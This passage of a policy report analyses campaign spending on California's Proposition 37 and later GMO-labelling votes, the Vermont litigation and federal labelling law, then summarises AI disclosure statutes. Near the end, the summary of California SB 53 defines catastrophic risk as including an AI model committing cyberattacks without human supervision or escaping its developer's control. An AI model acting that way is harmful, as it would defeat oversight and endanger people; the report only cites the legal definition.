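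Other recent work also disagrees about which side gains more from spending. *The direct democracy paradox* (2025) examined online advertising before 14 Swiss referendum dates. Measures with more Yes advertising were more likely to pass, but No advertising had no consistent link to defeat, the opposite of the older American result. *Health-related ballot measures more likely to pass* describes research at Washington University in St. Louis on 448 statewide measures in 34 American states from 2010 to 2024. Health measures were more likely to pass than others but especially sensitive to opposition spending. Both studies report correlations, which could be distorted if campaigns decide how much to spend based on a measure's chances.

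### What five to one might have done in 2012

These estimates allow a rough calculation of how Proposition 37 would have done if opponents had raised about $9 million, as supporters did, instead of $45 million, and nothing else had changed. The measure needed another 1.4 points to pass.

The table uses de Figueiredo and colleagues' estimate for the 102 closer measures and divides the 2012 sums by 2.3 to allow for inflation. They write that $100,000 changes the vote by about 0.9 points, but their coefficients apply to the square root of spending and imply less than 0.3 points at average levels, so the table uses the coefficients. For the other two studies, it uses Aspuru and Navarro's count of 18,301 commercials for the two sides of Proposition 37 combined. It assumes that the commercials were split five to one in favour of No, like the money, and spread evenly over about a dozen media markets,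 which gives roughly 1,270 No commercials and 250 Yes commercials in each market.

| Estimate | Rise in the Yes share if opponents had only matched supporters |
|---|---|
| De Figueiredo and colleagues | about 22 points |
| Stratmann | about 6 points |
| Aspuru and Navarro | about half a point |

By the first two estimates, the opponents' extra money easily decided the election, but by the third it did not. Aspuru and Navarro's figures imply that the commercials would have reduced the measure's margin by less than two points even if all 18,301 had opposed it, and the measure lost by 2.8 points.

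The top figure is probably too high. Given its margin of error, the true effect could be anywhere from about 2 to 42 points. The figure also implies that Proposition 37 would have won about 71 percent without the opponents' extra money. That was roughly its support among decided voters in September, which would mean the extra money caused the whole decline, but Jarvis's figures suggest that some decline was likely anyway. The 2012 opposition also spent about as much, after inflation, as the top 2 percent of campaigns in the data, and the estimate relies on very few cases at that level.

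Stratmann's figure involves a similar extrapolation. The measures he studied averaged 190 opposing commercials per county, and the later commercials in a long campaign probably achieve less than the first. The lowest figure is probably too low, because it leaves out mail, radio and online advertising. It also assumes that Los Angeles got no more commercials than a small rural market, though campaigns may well have concentrated on the largest audiences. The true effect therefore probably lies between the extremes. Since 1.4 points is close to the bottom of that range, the imbalance more likely than not decided the result, but the studies' estimates differ too much to settle the question.

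They disagree just as much about whether the supporters could have won by buying more advertising. Stratmann estimates that about 120 more Yes commercials in each market, or 1,400 across the state, would have been enough to pass the measure. Aspuru and Navarro estimate that the supporters would have needed at least 30,000 more, well above the number that both sides ran in the whole campaign.

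## Similar ballot measures, before and after 2012

Voters in other states have rejected all four labelling measures comparable to Proposition 37. Oregon's Measure 27 lost by more than two to one in 2002, and Washington's Initiative 522 lost narrowly in November 2013. In November 2014, Oregon's Measure 92 lost by 837 votes out of 1.5 million, and Colorado's Proposition 105 lost by almost two to one.

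| Measure | Raised against | Raised for | Main exemptions | Yes share | Lost by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon 2002 | $5.5 million | $0.2 million | Almost none: it covered restaurant meals, and meat from animals given engineered feed | 29.5% | 41 points |
| California 2012 | $45 million | $9 million | Alcohol, restaurant meals, organic food, meat and milk from animals given engineered feed | 48.6% | 2.8 points |
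| Washington 2013 | $22 million | $8 million | Alcohol, restaurant meals, food made with engineered enzymes, meat from animals given engineered feed | 48.9% | 2.2 points |
| Oregon 2014 | $21 million | $9 million | Restaurant meals, animal feed, meat and milk from animals given engineered feed | 49.97% | 0.06 points |
| Colorado 2014 | $17 million | $1 million | Alcohol, restaurant meals, animal feed, medical food, meat and milk from animals given engineered feed | 34.5% | 31 points |

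Oregon's margin was so small that a small change could have reversed the result. County clerks had set aside about 4,600 ballots, more than five times the margin, because the signatures did not match their records, and a judge refused to order them counted.

### What changed between 2002 and 2014

Support for labels in Oregon rose by 20 points between the 2002 and 2014 votes, although opponents' spending rose from about $4 to about $14 per vote cast. Supporters' spending grew much faster, from about 16 cents to about $6 per vote cast, because organic and natural-food companies had become large enough to pay for a statewide campaign. The idea was also more familiar after two close votes in neighbouring states and Vermont's adoption of a labelling law in spring 2014.

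The text had also changed. Measure 27 would have required labels on restaurant food, so opponents could describe it as a burden on every café in the state. The later measures exempted restaurants, and opponents then complained about loopholes. These complaints are nearly opposite, which suggests a sponsor can't write a labelling rule that avoids both, because a broad rule costs more and a narrow one looks arbitrary.

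After 2012, sponsors removed some of the faults that Californian editors had listed. Washington's measure did not ban the word "natural". Oregon's exempted pet food, which opponents in California had mocked Proposition 37 for covering. It also let citizens sue only if they were injured, and only over a knowing or intentional violation. Colorado's stated that it created no private right of action. At least on enforcement, Colorado's measure was the closest to the simple one that Kent Bradford thought might have passed in California, but it did far worse than the others.

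Monsanto, DuPont and the large food manufacturers paid for most of the opposition in Washington, as they had in California. Opponents again warned of higher grocery bills and extra work for farmers, as they had in Oregon in 2002. Labelling's early lead also shrank again. In Washington, the Elway Poll found voters in favour by 66% to 21% in September 2013, but by only 46% to 42% in late October.

The Grocery Manufacturers Association changed its methods in Washington after activists called for boycotts of food brands whose owners had given money against Proposition 37. It collected money from its members and gave about $11 million in its own name, roughly half the opposition's total, so that voters couldn't see which brands had paid. The state's attorney general sued, and in 2022 the association, by then renamed, paid $9 million to settle the case and apologised. By mid-October 2013 more than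 13,000 donors had given the measure's supporters $6.2 million, with a typical gift of about $25, while ten donors had given its opponents $17.2 million.

### What the money ratio explains

In these five votes, the Yes share was higher where opponents had a smaller fundraising advantage. Opponents raised about 27 times as much as supporters in Oregon in 2002, 17 times in Colorado, five times in California, 2.7 times in Washington and 2.3 times in Oregon in 2014.

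Differences in the states' politics don't explain that pattern, and allowing for them makes the money ratio look somewhat more important. Bovay and Alston estimated that each extra point of Obama's vote went with about half a point more support for Proposition 37. His share of the two-party vote in 2012 was about four points lower in Washington than in California, six points lower in Oregon and nine points lower in Colorado. If the same relationship held in those states, labels did about 2.5 points better in Washington than California's result would predict, about 4 points better in Oregon, and 9 points worse in Colorado.

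Oregon and Colorado offer the most useful comparison, because their measures were on the ballot on the same day and faced largely the same opponents. The opponents spent less per vote in Colorado (about $8) than in Oregon, yet won by a much larger margin. The main difference was the supporters' money, which came to about 50 cents a vote in Colorado and $6 in Oregon. This fits de Figueiredo and colleagues' finding that supporters' money matters about as much as opponents' money, and it counts against Michele Simon's view that more money would not have saved Proposition 37.

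The comparison between Oregon and Colorado is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Donors outside the two states probably chose Oregon because it seemed winnable. If so, spending in Colorado was low partly because the measure was already likely to lose there, and the low spending explains less of its 31-point defeat.

Turnout may have mattered as well. Washington voted in an odd-numbered year, when 1.75 million people voted on the measure, compared with about 3.1 million who had voted for president the year before. Older people make up a larger share of voters in such years, and in California they supported labels much less than young people did. The measure needed only another 1.1 points, so Washington might well have passed it in a presidential year.

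Urban and rural voters were also much more divided than the California precinct figures would suggest. In King County, which includes Seattle, 59.6 percent voted Yes, compared with 44 percent in the rest of Washington. In the wheat and fruit counties of Whitman and Yakima, about 28 percent voted Yes. These counties are also conservative, so the raw totals are not enough to tell how many farmers opposed labels because of their work.

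### Disclosure measures that passed

Industry money does not always defeat such a rule. California's Proposition 65 passed in 1986 with about 63 percent of the vote. It required businesses to give a "clear and reasonable warning" before exposing anyone to a chemical the state had listed as causing cancer or birth defects, and it banned discharges of those chemicals into sources of drinking water. Oil, chemical and farm companies raised roughly $5 million against it, several times what supporters had.

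Proposition 65 had many of the features that Proposition 37's opponents attacked 26 years later. Citizens who sued under it received a quarter of any penalty. It exempted public agencies and businesses with fewer than ten employees, and opponents told voters that this let off some of the worst polluters. Voters passed it anyway in 1986, so exemptions alone probably cannot defeat a popular measure.

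The clearest difference is the harm that voters feared. Scientists agreed that the chemicals on Proposition 65's list caused cancer or birth defects, and people could easily imagine them in tap water. Proposition 37's supporters could point to no such agreed harm. Proposition 65 also aimed to keep poisons out of the water, so even voters who cared nothing for warnings had a reason to support it. Its success is therefore weaker evidence about pure disclosure mandates than its fame suggests.

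Massachusetts voters passed a closer equivalent in November 2020, although it gave people access to information and did not require a label. Question 1, known as the *right-to-repair* measure, required carmakers to let owners and independent garages read the diagnostic and repair data that cars send wirelessly to their manufacturers, starting with 2022 models. General Motors, Toyota, Ford and other manufacturers spent about $26 million against it, and it passed with 75 percent of the vote.

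The carmakers' main argument also appealed to fear. Their advertisements warned that strangers could use the data to track drivers, and one showed a woman walking alone to her car through a dark parking garage. But supporters spent about $25 million, almost as much as the carmakers, so voters heard their reply too. Most of the supporters' money came from parts retailers such as AutoZone, which stood to gain from the measure, as organic companies did in 2012. Supporters' commercial interest in a measure therefore doesn't defeat it by itself.

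Question 1 also offered voters a practical benefit, a choice of garage and perhaps cheaper repairs. Supporters in Massachusetts could therefore appeal to household bills, as opponents of labelling had in California in 2012. Voters had some experience to judge by, since they had passed an earlier right-to-repair law in 2012 with more than 80 percent of the vote and could see that independent garages had survived.

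Independent garages supported the measure in almost every town. Proposition 37 had few local allies like them. Organic farmers and shops backed it, but the state's grocers and its main farm organisation opposed it, and a shopper was more likely to hear a local grocer complain about paperwork than praise the label.

Proposition 65 and the Massachusetts measure each had a simple purpose, which supporters could state in a sentence and opponents had trouble turning against them. "Right to know" was simple too, but it did not make clear what voters would do with the knowledge. Simpler texts don't explain the two successes. Proposition 65 left officials and courts to decide what a "clear and reasonable" warning was. The Massachusetts measure gave carmakers about a year to build a shared data system that did not exist. Carmakers sued within weeks, and the state did not win in the federal trial court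 until February 2025.

In May 2014, the same year as Oregon's second labelling vote, voters in Jackson County, in the south of the state, banned farmers from growing genetically engineered crops, with about 66 percent in favour. A ban restricts far more than a label does, and opponents, including the seed companies, raised more than twice as much as supporters. But their money did not overcome the case made by local organic seed growers, who could tell their neighbours that pollen from engineered sugar beets in nearby fields might ruin the growers' own crops.

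### Fights that never reach the ballot

Any list of such contests leaves out those that the two sides settled before a vote, including one that would have been among the most relevant to this comparison. In 2018 a property developer, Alastair Mactaggart, gathered enough signatures for a California initiative that would have let people find out what data companies held about them. Technology and telecommunications companies had begun to fund a campaign against it. The legislature passed a privacy law that June, and Mactaggart withdrew the initiative.

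The contests that take place are therefore an unrepresentative sample, because in them neither side would give way and an industry thought its money could change the result. Endogenous spending thus distorts this comparison as it does the statistical ones.

The five labelling votes were not independent tests. Four took place within two years, with the same funders and much the same arguments, so supporters could easily repeat a mistake from one campaign in the next. The two successful measures also each differed from Proposition 37 in several ways. Proposition 65 addressed a feared harm and included a discharge ban, while Question 1 offered a useful benefit and its two sides had equal money. Two cases can't show which of these features a disclosure rule needs.

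### The California measures of November 2026

Campaigns for and against the 14 statewide measures on California's ballot of 3 November 2026 spent nearly $1 billion, a record, according to *What we know about results in all 14 California ballot propositions* (Echelman, 2026). None of the six measures in the table concerned disclosure to consumers, but business interests or very wealthy people spent heavily on one side of each except Proposition 44, where the money against it came mainly from clinics. The amounts are the state regulator's totals for the largest contributors (FPPC, 2026). An asterisk marks totals that include money from committees working on several measures.

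| Measure | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40: one-time tax on billionaires | $32.4 million* | $169.8 million | Lost, 47.2 to 52.8 |
| 41: audits of programmes funded by new special taxes | $59.0 million | $33.4 million* | Lost |
| 42: ban on new state taxes on personal property | $159.4 million | $33.4 million* | Ahead, 51.6 to 48.4, on 9 November |
| 43: limits on local taxes | $16.3 million | $9.3 million* | Lost |
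| 44: spending rules for health clinics | $16.9 million* | $17.5 million | Lost |
| 45: deadlines for environmental reviews | $39.2 million | $29.5 million | Lost, 44.3 to 55.7, with 76% counted |

The figure against Proposition 45 is lower than the FPPC's $38.6 million because one opposing committee passed $9.1 million to another, and the FPPC counted that money twice. The corrected sum agrees with the $30 million reported in *Californians vote to keep environmental protections, even with the red tape* (Reyes-Velarde, 2026).

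Business groups lost three of the four measures they tried to pass. They spent about $115 million on Propositions 41, 43 and 45, and had more money than their opponents each time. Voters rejected Proposition 41 (KGTV, *California voters reject Proposition 41, AP reports*, 2026) and Proposition 43 (CBS News, *Proposition 43 rejected by California voters, AP projects*).

Proposition 45 was the costliest defeat after Proposition 41. The California Chamber of Commerce sponsored it and promised that faster approval of housing, water and transit projects would lower prices. Its donors included two large electricity companies and a committee funded partly by the Google executives Sergey Brin and Eric Schmidt. The other side had $30 million and, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *California Voters Reject Polluters-Backed Proposition 45* (2026), a coalition of more than 600 groups,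 including health workers and labour unions. Opponents also said that data centres would be among the projects to escape full review. The measure lost by 11 points to organised local opposition that had enough money to reach voters.

Spending to defeat a measure was more successful. Proposition 40, which would have taxed billionaires 5 percent of their wealth once, mainly to pay for health care, lost. *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked* (Hwang, 2026) attributes $378 million in spending to that defeat. That sum seems to cover Propositions 40, 41 and 42, since one committee, Building a Better California, gave almost $377 million to the campaigns against 40 and for 41 and 42. Opponents spent $169.8 million directly against Proposition 40. Supporters had at most $32.4 million, which also had to cover their campaigns against 41 and 42, so opponents outspent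 them by at least five to one, as opponents of Proposition 37 had done.

The result was also similar, a defeat by 5.6 points compared with 2.8 in 2012. But the opponents had political allies as well as money. Governor Newsom opposed the tax from early on, and so did Planned Parenthood and the California Teachers Association, which gave Democratic voters a reason to vote No unrelated to advertising. In 2012 the state's Democratic Party had supported the labelling measure.

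Only one of the business-backed measures, Proposition 42, seemed likely to pass, and it had almost five times as much money as its opponents. *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026) reported that its campaign presented it as protection for pensions and retirement accounts. This gave ordinary voters a benefit in a measure that billionaires had paid for. Proposition 42's lead still fell from eight points to about three as officials counted more votes.

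The 2026 results seem to support the older finding that money defeats measures more reliably than it passes them. A No campaign can attack the weakest clause in a long text, while a Yes campaign has to defend all of it. But the funding ratios also differed. The winning sides on 40 and 42 had about five times their opponents' money, while the business groups that lost on 41, 43 and 45 had less than twice as much. A very large sum can also pass a measure. In 2020 supporters of Proposition 22, on the employment status of app-based drivers, received $205 million of the $225 million raised, according to Ballotpedia's *Contributions to California ballot proposition campaigns*, and it passed. Ballotpedia News reports that the better-funded side won nine of California's ten costliest contests. The exception was the most expensive, a pair of sports-betting measures in 2022 whose backers spent against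 each other.

An industry can also lose when its opponents have more money. In 2022 California voters upheld a ban on flavoured tobacco after the tobacco industry forced a referendum on it. The ban's supporters raised $48 million and those against it raised $23 million.

A general reluctance to change the law may explain some of the 2026 defeats. The journalist David Weigel, quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Broke with Democrats On Ballot Initiatives* (2026), wrote that many liberal initiatives failed across the country on a day when Democrats won widely. Californians, however, rejected business proposals as well as a union's, and they approved Propositions 1 and 3, a housing bond and a tax on high incomes, with about 59 percent each. Neither measure faced an opposing committee large enough for the FPPC to list.

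The union behind the billionaire tax has promised to return to the ballot in 2028, but Proposition 42 could stop that attempt if the result holds. In 2026 the tax's opponents paid for Proposition 42 as well as the campaign against the tax, whereas the opponents of Proposition 37 paid only to keep the law as it was.

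## Food labelling through legislatures, courts and Congress

Supporters of labelling lost all four statewide votes between 2012 and 2014, but they did better when they took the same policy to state legislatures. Connecticut passed a labelling law in June 2013, seven months after California rejected Proposition 37. Maine's became law in January 2014 without the governor's signature, according to the Maine State Law and Legislative Reference Library's *History and Final Disposition LD 718*. Neither law led to any food being labelled, because each had a *trigger clause* that delayed it until other states had acted.

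### Laws that waited for other states

Connecticut's condition was very hard to meet. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Genetically-Engineered Food* (2013) required four other states to pass similar laws, including at least one bordering Connecticut. The northeastern states among them also needed a combined population of more than 20 million. Nutritional Outlook's *Connecticut and Maine's GMO-labeling bills are dormant until other states join in* put the population of the northeastern states other than New York, Pennsylvania and New Jersey at only 10.9 million. Adding New Jersey's 8.8 million would still have left the total just short, so the law could not take effect unless New York or Pennsylvania passed one too.

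The International Business Times article *'Army of Lobbyists' Led By Monsanto Helped Neuter GMO Labeling Law* attributed the clause to lobbying by Monsanto and the Biotechnology Industry Organization, a trade association. But the speaker of Connecticut's House, Brendan Sharkey, had raised economic concerns before the legislature added the clause, according to CT News Junkie's *Connecticut Still Alone on Passing GMO Labeling Bill* (2013). A small state that labels food alone risks higher prices or fewer products in its shops. Governor Dannel Malloy hoped the law would prompt other states to act, but two labelling bills in neighbouring Massachusetts had already died in committee.

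Maine's law would take effect only once five adjoining states, including Maine, required labels. Maine borders only New Hampshire, so that one state could block the law on its own. The Maine House backed this version by 141 votes to 4, and supporters argued that it would keep Maine from becoming an "outlier" (Produce Grower, reprinting the *Bangor Daily News*). The law was due to lapse if the condition was not met by 1 January 2018. A later bill would have extended the deadline to 2022, but the law expired on schedule, according to the *Maine Revised Statutes*.

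Maine's text avoided several faults that Californian editors had found in Proposition 37. The Maine Legislature's *An Act To Protect Maine Food Consumers' Right To Know* ruled out private lawsuits, protected shops that relied on a supplier's sworn statement, and banned the word "natural" only on food that needed a label. Legislators in both states could therefore vote for popular, fairly well-drafted labelling rules, but the trigger meant that no company had to print a label. Lobbyists could not have had such a clause added to Proposition 37 once its text was final.

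### Vermont acts alone

Vermont's legislature passed Act 120 without the trigger in April 2014. The vote was 28 to 2 in the Senate and 114 to 30 in the House, according to a Vermont Law School presentation. The act would make labels compulsory from 1 July 2016.

The act closely resembled Proposition 37. It required labels on engineered food to say "produced with genetic engineering", or a version with "partially" or "may be", and barred makers from calling such food "natural". The main exemptions were also similar, and they produced the kind of contrast that No on 37 had advertised. Most products containing meat were exempt because the federal government regulates their labels, so a can of vegetable soup could need a label when a can of vegetable beef soup did not, as Agri-Pulse's *Will Vermont's GMO Labeling Bill Really Tell You What's in* pointed out. Such examples had helped to defeat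 Proposition 37, but the Vermont bill still passed both houses by large majorities.

The Grocery Manufacturers Association and three other trade groups sued, arguing among other things that the act violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A mandatory label is *compelled commercial speech*, a statement that the law forces a business to make, and the result depended on how strictly the court would review the requirement. Chief Judge Christina Reiss of the U.S. District Court for the District of Vermont ruled on 27 April 2015 in *Grocery Manufacturers Association v. Sorrell*.

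### The Zauderer test

Courts are usually suspicious of laws that control what people say. Even a restriction on commercial speech must ordinarily advance a substantial public interest directly and go no further than necessary. Companies wanted Reiss to apply that test to Act 120 because the state would have struggled to prove that labels were necessary.

The state relied on an easier test from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertising. Ohio required lawyers who advertised to warn clients that they might have to pay some costs even if they lost. The Court upheld the rule because it made lawyers add a fact and did not stop them from saying anything. Under *Zauderer*, a state can require a business to state a plain, uncontroversial fact about what it sells if the requirement is reasonably related to a proper aim, such as preventing deception. The state doesn't have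 to show that a label is the best way to achieve that aim.

Reiss had to decide whether the Vermont label qualified. The companies argued that it did not, because engineered food was among the most controversial subjects in consumer affairs. She ruled that for the label to fail on that ground, the statement itself had to be controversial, and a heated debate about the law was not enough. Whether a food contains engineered ingredients is a matter of fact. A company that feared the label would alarm customers could print next to it that the FDA saw no material difference between engineered food and other food.

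Vermont's harder task was to justify requiring the label. In 1996 the regional federal appeals court had blocked an earlier Vermont law that required labelling of milk from cows treated with a synthetic growth hormone. Vermont had defended that law only by citing consumers' interest and their right to know, and the court held that curiosity alone could not justify forcing a company to speak. The legislators who wrote Act 120 therefore recorded other reasons, including disputed studies of health effects, risks to neighbouring crops, and religious objections to altering living things. Reiss accepted these as substantial interests without deciding whether the health concerns were correct.

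Sponsors of a labelling law therefore face an awkward choice between arguments that are safe in a campaign and arguments that help in court. "Right to know" was the safest message in California's campaign, while the health claims let opponents quote the American Medical Association. In the Vermont case, the disputed health evidence helped the state, and "right to know" was its weakest argument. Other appeals courts need not follow that 1996 decision, but a sponsor who keeps health out of a campaign may still need a reason beyond consumer curiosity to defend the law in court.

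The exemptions also mattered much less in court than they had to voters. Under *Zauderer*, a state can address only part of a problem, and Reiss held that Vermont's legislature could "take one step at a time".

Reiss thought the companies would probably defeat the ban on "natural" at trial, and found its extension to "any words of similar import" too vague to enforce fairly. The same clause had been one of Proposition 37's main weaknesses. She also thought federal law probably overrode the act for meat and poultry products. But she refused to suspend any of the act before trial, because the companies had not shown they would suffer irreparable harm from the parts they were likely to defeat.

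### What companies said about their costs

The lawsuit also produced sworn evidence about the cost of labels. The No campaign's $400 estimate in 2012 depended on manufacturers changing their ingredients. In the Vermont case, however, companies including PepsiCo, Coca-Cola and Kraft, all major donors to that campaign, said that making many of their foods without engineered ingredients was virtually impossible, and that they would have to relabel the "vast majority" of their products to keep selling in the state.

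That is what Carter, Gruère and colleagues had predicted for California, and it is strong evidence against the $400 figure. The companies' reasons were partly specific to Vermont, where they said the deadline was too close to change planting and supply contracts. But they also cited the prevalence of engineered crops across the country, which would have been as great an obstacle in California.

Ben & Jerry's, which supported the act, expected relabelling to cost about $500 for each of its roughly 70 product versions, or $35,000 in all. Clif Bar, a maker of snack bars, estimated $500 to $1,950 per version. At those rates, relabelling PepsiCo's 1,700 versions would have cost between $0.9 million and $3.3 million. PepsiCo and the other objecting companies said the larger burden would come from making, storing and delivering separate stock for Vermont. They gave no total for this, saying it was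 difficult or impossible to calculate.

### From one state to a national law

A company could avoid the cost of keeping separate stock for Vermont by using the same label everywhere. Campbell Soup announced in January 2016 that it would label its products nationwide and support a mandatory federal standard. General Mills, Mars, Kellogg and ConAgra announced national labels in March. Vermont, with about 626,000 people, had changed packaging across the country because its law applied to products made for a national market.

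Most of the industry still wanted Congress to intervene. The House had passed a bill in July 2015 that would have made labelling voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service's *Constitutional Implications of State GE Food Labeling Laws* (2015) noted that the bill raised the question of whether it would override Vermont's act. The Senate blocked a similar bill in March 2016. With Vermont's deadline approaching, senators from both parties negotiated a compromise that made disclosure compulsory but let companies choose how to disclose. President Obama signed it on 29 July 2016, four weeks after Vermont's law took effect.

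The federal act immediately ended state labelling through *preemption*, in which federal law displaces state law on the same matter. It also ended the Vermont lawsuit before the appeals court ruled, so Reiss's reading of *Zauderer* remained the view of one trial judge.

Vermont had hardly enforced its act by then. Under the state's rules, officials would presume until January 2017 that any unlabelled packaged food had left its maker before the deadline. Companies had therefore added the labels shoppers saw that summer to prepare for the act, and none had paid a fine.

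### The federal disclosure rule

The federal act replaced "genetic engineering" with a less familiar word, "bioengineered", and let companies choose between text, a symbol and a code that shoppers scan with a phone. Food counts as bioengineered if it contains genetic material modified in a laboratory in a way that conventional breeding could not achieve and that does not occur in nature.

Congress left the details to the Department of Agriculture, which announced its rule in December 2018. Because Congress wanted to avoid "a patchwork of state rules", as Science 2.0's *The National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Law List Is Announced* (2018) put it, the country had by then gone more than two years without compulsory labels. Companies did not have to comply until 1 January 2022, about five and a half years after Vermont's law lost its force.

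The rule allows each ingredient to contain up to 5 percent of bioengineered material if its presence is accidental or technically unavoidable. It exempts restaurants, food makers with annual receipts below $2.5 million, and meat and milk from animals given engineered feed. The department also added a fourth way to comply, which was to give shoppers a number to text.

The most important exclusion covered highly refined ingredients, such as sugar from engineered beets and oil from engineered soybeans. Refining can leave no detectable genetic material, and the department decided that food without detectable material was not bioengineered. Much of the engineered content of American food is in these ingredients, so many soft drinks and snacks that would have needed a label in Vermont did not need one under the federal rule.

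| | Words on the package | Maximum state or federal penalty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 37 | "Genetically Engineered" (raw food), "Partially Produced with Genetic Engineering" or similar (processed food) | $1,000 a day, plus damages to consumers | Rejected in 2012 |
| Connecticut | "Produced with Genetic Engineering" | $1,000 a day per product | Never took effect |
| Maine | "Produced with Genetic Engineering" | $1,000 a day per product in each shop | Never took effect, expired in 2018 |
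| Vermont | "Produced with genetic engineering" or similar | $1,000 a day per product | In force for four weeks in 2016 |
| Federal act | "Bioengineered", or a symbol, code or text-message number | No fines, but the department can publish the results of its audits | Compulsory since 2022 |

### The courts widen the rule

In 2020 a group of retailers and consumer organisations sued the department over the word "bioengineered", the scannable codes and the exclusion of refined food. The federal trial court in northern California upheld most of the rule. It found the text-message option defective but left it in place while the department reconsidered, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Provisions of USDA's Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rule*.

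On 31 October 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled unanimously for the plaintiffs on two of the three issues. According to FDLI's *Natural Grocers v. Rollins*, the court held that the department made a legal error by excluding food whose engineered material was undetectable. The act's definition depends on what food contains, whether or not a test can find it. The judges also held that the trial court should have struck down the code and text-message provisions. They allowed the department to keep the word "bioengineered".

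On 3 August 2026 the trial court set a deadline of 1 January 2028 for the changes to take effect, leaving the old rule in place until then. It refused the department's request to keep the code and text-message options until 2029. Begley and Schultz (2026), in *Court Sets January 1, 2028 Deadline to Address Key USDA Bioengineered Rule*, reported that the department planned to propose a new definition of bioengineered food in the summer of 2026 and new rules on codes and text messages in spring 2027. If the department has not replaced the provisions by the deadline, they will cease to apply, and companies that relied on them will have to change their labels.

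The ruling could make labels far more common. The estimate in Inklebarger (2026), *Roughly 80% of US food products will be labeled GMO by 2028*, matches the top of the range in Vermont's 2014 finding that up to 80 percent of processed food might contain engineered ingredients. Inklebarger's figure is probably too high, because some exemptions will remain and the department may write a narrower definition. Some companies may also change their ingredients, though companies told the Vermont court that this was rarely possible.

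### What labels did to attitudes and sales

Opponents had argued for years that mandatory labels would frighten people. The companies in the Vermont case said a label would tell shoppers not to buy the product.

*Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* (Kolodinsky and Lusk, 2018) compared surveys of Vermonters with surveys of other Americans before and after labels appeared in Vermont. It subtracted the change in the rest of the country from the change in Vermont, a method called *difference-in-differences*, to remove the effect of national news and trends. It estimated that labelling reduced opposition to engineered food by 19 percent.

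Shoppers may have felt more in control once they could tell which products were engineered, or they may have found a plain sentence on a familiar soup can less alarming than the debate about labelling. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Several companies used the new labels nationwide, so other Americans saw some of them too, which would make the true effect larger than the estimate. But Vermonters had also just lived through a two-year political argument that the rest of the country had mostly missed. If that argument had temporarily raised opposition, the comparison would overstate the labels' effect. Still, the study does not support the claim that labels cause alarm.

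Sales data also contradict the companies' prediction. In *GMO and Non-GMO Labeling Effects*, Adalja, Liaukonytė and colleagues (2022) used the same law to study purchases and found that Vermont's compulsory labels had no effect on demand for the products that carried them. Legislative activity on labelling did affect purchases by making shoppers more aware of the subject, and differences in that awareness explained 36 percent of the adoption of new products with voluntary "non-GMO" labels. The researchers concluded that these voluntary labels may already have given concerned shoppers the information they needed.

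That result is awkward for both supporters and opponents of labelling. If compulsory labels left sales unchanged, they did little to help people make different choices, which was their stated purpose. The organic and non-GMO companies that paid for the ballot campaigns may have gained customers from the publicity even where they lost the vote.

Neither study measured food prices, so there is no direct test of whether labelling raises grocery bills. The companies' evidence in Vermont suggests that printing a label costs little and that keeping separate stock for one state is the expensive part. A national rule removes most of that expense.

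### What the legislative route achieved

Opponents of labelling could outspend its supporters on television in four states, but advertising had little effect on the vote in Vermont's legislature. Lobbying still mattered, and in Connecticut it helped produce a law with no practical effect. Legislation worked in Vermont because the legislature was willing to act alone and because food companies sell the same packages everywhere. Proposition 37 would have put much more pressure on companies if it had passed, since California's population was about 60 times Vermont's.

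Congress could have overridden that law just as easily. The rule that protects California initiatives from amendment binds only the state legislature, and federal preemption overrides initiatives and ordinary statutes alike. Preemption also threatens state AI laws.

The industry got a good deal from Congress. It gained a single national standard, more than five years without compulsory labels, a less familiar term on the label and no fines, and it kept refined ingredients out of the rule until the courts intervened. Supporters of labelling got a weaker disclosure than the one Californians had narrowly rejected, but it applied in all 50 states, including the four whose voters had turned labels down. The act also gave them a legal definition, which they used to win in the Ninth Circuit after the department's rule left out much of the food they wanted labelled.

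## AI disclosure rules in legislatures

Legislatures have written the main AI disclosure rules, as they wrote the food-labelling laws that succeeded. California enacted four in 2024 and 2025, New York enacted two in December 2025, and the European Union put similar duties into its AI Act of 2024. None went before voters. The table gives their main terms as of December 2026.

| Rule | Who must disclose what | Largest penalty | Who may sue | In force |
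|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers: a report on each new model, and a safety framework from the largest | $1 million per violation | Attorney General | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers: similar documents | $1 million per violation | State officials | 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 942 | Makers of generative AI: data embedded in images, video and sound, and a free tool to read them | $5,000 per day, or $50,000 for falsely claiming the exemption for disability aids | Attorney General, city and county lawyers | 2 August 2026 |
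| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI: a summary of their training data | None stated | Nobody named | 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots: a notice that the chatbot is not human | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Anyone the violation injures | 1 January 2026 |
| New York advertising law | Advertisers: a notice that a performer is synthetic | $1,000, then $5,000 for later violations | State officials | June 2026 |
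| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers and business users of AI: chatbot notices, marks on AI content, labels on deepfakes | €15 million or 3 percent of world turnover, whichever is higher | National authorities | 2 August 2026 |

### Safety frameworks in California and New York

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a short report with each new model, giving its release date, intended uses and any general restrictions on use, according to the copy of the statute in AGORA's archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish a safety framework. In their model reports, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part.

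A risk is catastrophic under the act if a single incident could foreseeably kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon, such as a biological weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

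SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes. If it breaks its own rules, the Attorney General can seek the same penalty as for publishing nothing. The act therefore goes slightly beyond disclosure, although each company decides what to promise. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's yearly revenue. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so the act sets no fine for smaller ones that ignore their reporting duties.

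The public will see only part of what companies report. Developers must tell the Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The public records law does not cover these reports, and from 2027 the office will publish only anonymised yearly summaries. Companies can also redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

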